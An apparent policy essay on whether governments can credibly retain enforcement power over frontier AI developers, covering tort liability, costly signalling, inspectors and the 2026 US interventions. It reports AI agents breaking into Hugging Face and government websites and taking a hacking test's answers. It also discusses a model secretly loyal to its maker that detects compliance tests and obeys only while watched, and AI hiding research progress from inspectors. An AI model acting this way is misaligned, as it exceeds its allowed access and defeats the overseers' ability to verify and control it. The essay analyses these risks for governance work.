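Courts could not do most of this under current law. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* notes that US law requires victims to prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo says courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers. The politics may be changing, since Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety.

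In a smaller case in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and several other services. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) describes the reported loss of data as fairly benign, since the agents took the answers to a hacking test. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. By August, more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked the company to preserve its documents, according to Axios. If victims sued under Weil's scheme, a jury could also consider what worse harm the company had risked.

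Developers might respond by preventing only the small accidents. For example, a company could keep its AI out of clinical trials but leave it just as willing to deceive people. Weil acknowledges this problem and wants courts to weight EP heavily, so that developers pay most for the accidents most closely connected to the larger danger. But if a developer prevents every small accident, courts will have no case in which to apply the formula.

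Developers might also move abroad. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, notes that a court may be unable to collect damages from a foreign company with few assets in the country where the harm occurred, and suggests treaties under which countries enforce one another's judgments. Liability would also do little to deter harm if the government took over the leading developers, because governments are often immune from lawsuits and officials care more about politics than damages.

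A fast takeoff may leave no time for a lawsuit over a smaller harm. A developer that keeps its best model for its own research has no patients or customers for the model to harm, and the model could go from harmless to uncontrollable within months. If the model injures nobody outside the company in that time, nobody can sue and the developer pays no damages.

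## Whether governments can show that they will keep their authority

Deposits and licences make a developer's forecast matter less, but they do not change it. A government could try to change the forecast by showing developers that it will still be able to enforce its rules in 2032. A promise is not enough, because a government that expected to lose its authority would promise the same. The developer needs a credible signal, which is an act that would be impossible or not worthwhile for a government that could not enforce its rules or did not intend to.

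### How a threat becomes believable

The economist Thomas Schelling worked on this problem in the 1950s, when the United States had promised to defend distant allies and had to convince its enemies that it would go to war for them. According to *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025), his solution was for states to tie their own hands, for instance by making it impossible to back down. An army that has burned the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to expect a fight.

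*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes tying hands from sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands by doing something that will hurt them only if they fail to follow through, such as making a public threat that would anger voters if they backed down. They sink costs by using up resources in advance, for example to mobilise troops, which they lose whether or not anyone later tests the threat.

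Suppose a government doesn't intend to enforce a rule but would gain $5 billion if developers believed it would. It would be willing to spend $1 billion to convince them, so spending that much doesn't show that a government is serious. A serious government would have to spend more than $5 billion to distinguish itself. It would be less expensive to tie its hands by arranging to suffer a political loss if it fails to enforce the rule. If there is an even chance that some developer will break the rule, a loss worth more than $10 billion is enough to deter a bluff, and a government that enforces the rule never suffers that loss.

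The leaders Fearon describes want to communicate what they care about, but the developer in this argument doubts what the state will be able to do. A president who stakes their career on collecting a fine in 2032 will want to collect it. If the company is too strong by then, the state still won't get the money, even though the president will lose their career over it.

When a state spends money on something it will need, the spending can increase its ability to act as well as prove it. Mobilising troops is expensive, but it also puts an army in the field. Inspectors, engineers and a way to switch off data centres could similarly strengthen a government's position against an AI company. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2021) adds instalment costs to Fearon's list, and the inspectors' and engineers' salaries are a good example. The government has to pay them every year, so a developer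 can see whether it keeps doing so.

### What a sceptical developer would want to see

A sceptical developer would want evidence that the state will notice a takeoff, act before it is over, and have means of enforcement that the company's AI cannot defeat. In futures with a fast takeoff, the chance that the state keeps its authority is then roughly

s = chance of noticing × chance of acting in time × chance that the means work

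where each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. A state with a 90% chance at every step has an s of 0.73. If its chance of acting in time is only 30%, s falls to 0.24. Perfect means would then raise s only to 0.27, while doubling the chance of acting in time would raise it to 0.49. Better weapons or more data centre switches are therefore a poor investment for a government that would use them too late.

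### Reports and inspectors

A takeoff would start inside a company, so a government that waits for public signs may miss its start. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report how much of their research AI contributes, how quickly their software becomes more efficient, and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems. The spending figures would help officials estimate the returns to research effort, which determine whether progress speeds up.

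*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now, but spend almost any amount of money on becoming able to regulate later. It describes a light reporting rule, proposed under President Biden, that would have required about five companies to email the Commerce Department every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

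A company can leave things out of an email, so Chan and colleagues also suggest placing independent auditors inside some companies. They compare these auditors to the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American banks. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) recommend resident inspectors too, along with regular interviews of company employees and a hotline whose staff know how to recognize an AI emergency.

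Winter and Bullock illustrate the need for a hotline with a scenario in which a company's new AI speeds up its research tenfold. A few employees are alarmed, but they don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Officials have heard of intelligence explosions but think other threats matter more. A hotline would help only if employees could use it safely. Winter and Bullock note that the extra whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to deal with catastrophic risks. A bipartisan bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect anyone who tells the government about a substantial and specific danger, even if the company has broken no law.

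A developer can see beforehand whether inspectors have arrived and what they may look at. It can also judge whether they understand what they see. This is less reassuring for the government, because an inspector who needs the company's AI to explain the company's research will notice only what that AI reveals. Inspectors could also abuse their access by passing trade secrets to a rival the government prefers.

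The law also has to specify which companies to inspect. Many proposals cover any model whose training takes more than a set amount of computing power. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that OpenAI's o1-mini probably fell below the usual threshold, although it outperformed many leading models at programming. They expect the threshold to work even less well if automated research finds ways to train models with less computing power, so it could fail just when a takeoff begins. They also ask whether the law should cover a small model if a large, regulated model designed it.

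Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate whole companies, such as those that spend more than a certain amount on AI research each year. This suits the problem of a developer outgrowing the state, since its power may come from thousands of systems working together. But it could miss a newcomer that finds a much cheaper method. Tech Policy Press defends a limited role for computing power, because officials can measure it and know it before training starts, but recommends combining it with tests of what models can do.

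### Powers ready in advance

Once officials notice a takeoff, they may have only weeks to respond. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed just 27 bills that became law in 2023. Any useful power therefore probably has to exist beforehand. Winter and Bullock recommend considering rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. For example, once AI does 95% of a company's research work, a law could order the company to pause its automated research until inspectors have seen its test results.

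Such a law would make it harder for the government to back down, because the pause would begin without another vote and officials who wanted to avoid it would have to act openly. A developer could read the law years in advance, but it could also see whether the trigger was out of date. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on another model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, although this would give unelected officials more power.

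Wasil and colleagues also want the government to write response plans and rehearse them. A rehearsal would let both the government and a participating developer time the response. If officials took nine days to get from the first alarm to a pause, the developer would learn that it has nine days, even if the government chose not to publish the number.

A president can act fastest with a power that needs nobody else's approval, but such a power is also the easiest to abuse. Winter and Bullock deliberately left broader emergency powers out of their recommendations because they worry that a government could use them to entrench itself and punish its opponents. A power that lapsed after a month unless Congress renewed it would be safer. But a government could do a lot of damage in a month to a company it wanted to punish, and it might need longer than that to stop a takeoff.

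### Means that the company's AI cannot defeat

Authority over data centres is the most direct means of enforcement, because an official who can cut the electricity to a building does not have to persuade the AI running there. A government could demonstrate this authority by pausing one research workload for an afternoon while the developer watches. However, the developer would also learn which control it has to get around, for example by moving some of its work abroad.

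Better software could make the chips that a government can't control more important. Suppose a government can switch off 99% of a company's chips. If software efficiency then doubles nine times, as it might within a year and a half of an intelligence explosion, the remaining 1% could do about five times as much work as all the chips could before. Control over chips therefore works best early, and the government needs to find nearly all of them.

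Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power to pause research could let a government slow down every company except its favourite. The favourite would then gain a lead over its rivals, and might eventually outgrow the state that had helped it.

The government also needs people who can tell what a company's AI is doing, but private employers can pay many times what governments offer. Winter and Bullock report that Britain's AI Security Institute gets about ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, and they think even the British figure is far too low. They suggest a reserve corps of private experts whom the US government could call on in an emergency. This would be cheap, but many of the best candidates would work for the companies they had to investigate and might own shares in them. The staff would also need capable AI that the company under investigation neither built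 nor runs.

Enforcement could also be built into the company's own AI. Law-following AI is designed to refuse illegal orders and avoid illegal methods. If a company's automated workforce followed the law, its executives could not use it to hide assets, hack an agency or defy a court. A government could test in advance whether the AI follows the law. However, a model secretly loyal to the company might detect the test and follow the law only until it was over.

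The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* points out that the law will always have gaps and that clever AI will be good at finding them. This matters because a company might outgrow the state without breaking any law. An AI workforce that refused every illegal order could still help its company grow, buy up its suppliers and make the government dependent on it.

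The same article is mainly about AI that the government uses. Obedient AI would not refuse illegal orders as soldiers and civil servants can, so the article proposes that Congress approve each AI system before the executive branch uses it for sensitive work such as criminal investigations or domestic military operations. That would protect citizens, but it could also delay the tools officials need to keep up with a fast-moving company.

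### What the American government did in 2026

Governments dealt with AI companies more forcefully in 2026 than in earlier years, and the table compares some of the main episodes.

| Episode | How officials learned of the problem | Speed | What the government could do | Was the aim safer AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order against Anthropic's models | Apparently from Amazon | Quick, but after release | Remove two models for 19 days | Unclear |
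| Pentagon's designation of Anthropic | From contract negotiations | Quick, then months in court | Shut the company out of defence supply chains | No |
| White House accord | No public authority gets the reports | First deadline after three months | Ask for voluntary action | Partly |
| NSA's cryptography request | From the companies | Months | Ask for a pause | Mainly national security |
| California's suit against OpenAI | The break-in was public | Four months after the break-in | Ask a court for a remedy | Yes |

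According to an October article on Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. This is the year's clearest evidence that the American government can act quickly and that a leading developer will obey. But it is little evidence that officials can spot a danger themselves. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the trigger was apparently a report from Amazon about a way around one model's safeguards. The government had no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for danger.

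The order also had a weak legal basis. The Brennan Center (2026) describes it as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether export law applies, because the officials who administer it have said that potential access to a model's future answers is not an export. Officials could have tried to list the models themselves as controlled goods, but the category that would have covered model weights was part of a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

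Just Security argues that courts would immediately block a compulsory permit system for AI models unless an existing statute supported it or Congress passed a new one. President Trump's June executive order on advanced models invoked no such statute and called for a voluntary framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to customers that the federal government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says it did so under pressure from the administration. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

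Companies seem to obey the government even where it might lose in court, because they need contracts, export permission and official goodwill. Informal pressure therefore works well today, but it would work less well on a company that no longer needed any of these. An unpublished framework also does little to bind the government, because voters cannot punish officials for abandoning a rule they have never seen.

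The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that the government can hurt a company that resists it and that the courts are slow. A federal judge in California granted the company a preliminary injunction on 26 March. A ruling in August found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. An appeals ruling in September, on a parallel designation under a different law, accepted the argument that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

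More than seven months had passed since the injunction, which is longer than a fast takeoff might last. The government could pressure the company without waiting for the courts to finish, but a company with a good legal argument could use the delay to its advantage.

Winter and Bullock think the government appeared to be punishing a domestic company for taking lawful positions in a contract negotiation, by abusing powers meant for wartime and foreign enemies. They add that a government might need to do the same things, quickly, in a real emergency. The dispute shows that the government has such powers, but not that it would use them against a developer that skipped its safety tests.

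### Why arbitrary force deters little

A penalty encourages testing only if testing makes the penalty less likely. In the earlier example, the tests were worth $3 billion to the developer because they removed a 30% chance of a $10 billion penalty. Suppose instead that the government punishes companies it dislikes, so a developer that runs the tests still faces a 25% chance of the same penalty. The tests are then worth only $500 million, less than their $1 billion cost, so the developer skips them even if it is sure that the state will keep its authority.

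A developer that has watched the government punish a rival for political reasons may spend its money on lobbyists instead of tests. Published thresholds and a formal testing process would help prevent this, and the developer would also know exactly what it has to do to avoid a penalty.

### A voluntary accord and a secret request

The September White House accord is only "morally binding", according to Görgen, and the outside auditors it recommends report to each company's own board. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of consequences for companies that break the agreement, but did not specify them.

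According to Reuters, the White House set deadlines on 3 December. Six companies are to have safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before the standards exist. The deadlines make the accord slightly more informative, because everyone will be able to see whether the companies and the government meet them. If a company misses its deadline and faces no consequences, other developers will have some reason to doubt the government's resolve.

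The government has been stricter in private. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports for Axios that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and occasionally slows their release. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and calls the NSA the only federal agency with the staff and skill to test the best models for danger.

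The administration's largest known intervention was to ask Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause research on using AI to break encryption, which keeps online messages and payments secret. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that their AI was making unexpectedly fast progress towards breaking widely used encryption. Wheatley (2026), citing Reuters, says in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that Anthropic paused in October and the other two in November. VandeHei was less certain that all of them had complied.

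Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote in their joint statement of 5 December that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models, had promptly told the government, and had consulted it closely on what to disclose. The companies planned to move their own systems to safer encryption by the middle of 2027, but they did not announce a pause. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

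If the companies did pause, this episode is better evidence than the June order that the government has kept its authority. It concerned research on unreleased models, which is where a takeoff would begin, and the government influenced it before any public harm. But the government learned of the progress from the companies, and a developer that wanted to outgrow the state would not have told the NSA.

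The next steps may also be hard to enforce. Wheatley reports that the NSA is considering security clearances for researchers, limits on what commercial models can do, and a first look at new code-breaking discoveries. Security experts doubt this is feasible because the companies employ researchers from around the world and foreign laboratories could continue the work. One of them, Christopher Soghoian, said nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". The US government also tried to restrict advanced encryption in the early 1990s and failed.

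On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to the Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). It said it was protecting AI companies from foreign spies so that they could develop their technology at full speed. Whatever happened in private, this statement makes it harder for the government to restrain the companies later, because officials who order one to slow down will have to explain why they are doing something they said they were not doing.

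### What governments failed to see

Officials were much worse at detecting violations than at punishing them. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Görgen reports that OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. By then, the government had gone about three months without knowing of the breach. Days later, OpenAI published its own reporting rules with a list of incidents, but left this one out.

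OpenAI's agents had also accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in the middle of the year. OpenAI did not notice the intrusions; researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found them. The Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to withdraw its models in June, but it did not discover the intrusion into its own website.

These incidents were fairly small, and nobody was trying to conceal a takeoff. That makes the failures more worrying, because a company that wanted to hide its progress would leave fewer traces than agents that wander onto public websites. The incidents also show that even an honest company's reports are unreliable, because the company may not know what its systems have done, so inspectors would need to examine the systems' own records.

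The July break-in at Hugging Face was easier to see, and it led to the government action that most resembles safety enforcement. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Görgen, citing the New York Times, adds that employees had warned managers months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring new models during tests. The managers replied that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

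That is similar to the choice in the invented example, where a developer decides whether to spend three months on tests. If California wins a large judgment soon, developers will have reason to think courts punish this kind of haste. But the case has only begun, and OpenAI may win or settle for an amount too small to matter to it.

### Authority today and authority after a takeoff

A developer that expects to outgrow the state in 2030 already believes that the state was the stronger of the two in 2026. Suppose it gives the state an even chance of keeping its authority. The June order gives the developer no reason to change that estimate, because the order would have worked equally well whether or not the state later lost its authority.

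More useful evidence would come from tests that a government would probably fail if it were going to lose control. For instance, a cooperating company could use its best AI to hide a simulated research breakthrough, and inspectors could try to find it. Suppose the inspectors would succeed 80% of the time if the state is going to keep its authority, and 30% of the time if it is not. A developer that initially gave the state a 50% chance of keeping its authority should raise that estimate to 73% if the inspectors succeed, and lower it to 22% if they fail.

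The government would have to repeat the test with each new generation of AI, because success against this year's systems is weak evidence of success against next year's. If inspectors found nine out of ten hidden breakthroughs one year and five out of ten the next, developers would have a reason to discount future rules more heavily. A government that doubts its own inspectors will therefore be reluctant to publish the results.

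Even a good record would not show why the government would use its power. In 2026 the government acted over a contract dispute and national secrets as well as safety. A developer could conclude that the state will still be able to punish it in 2032, but doubt that the punishment will depend on whether the developer ran its tests.
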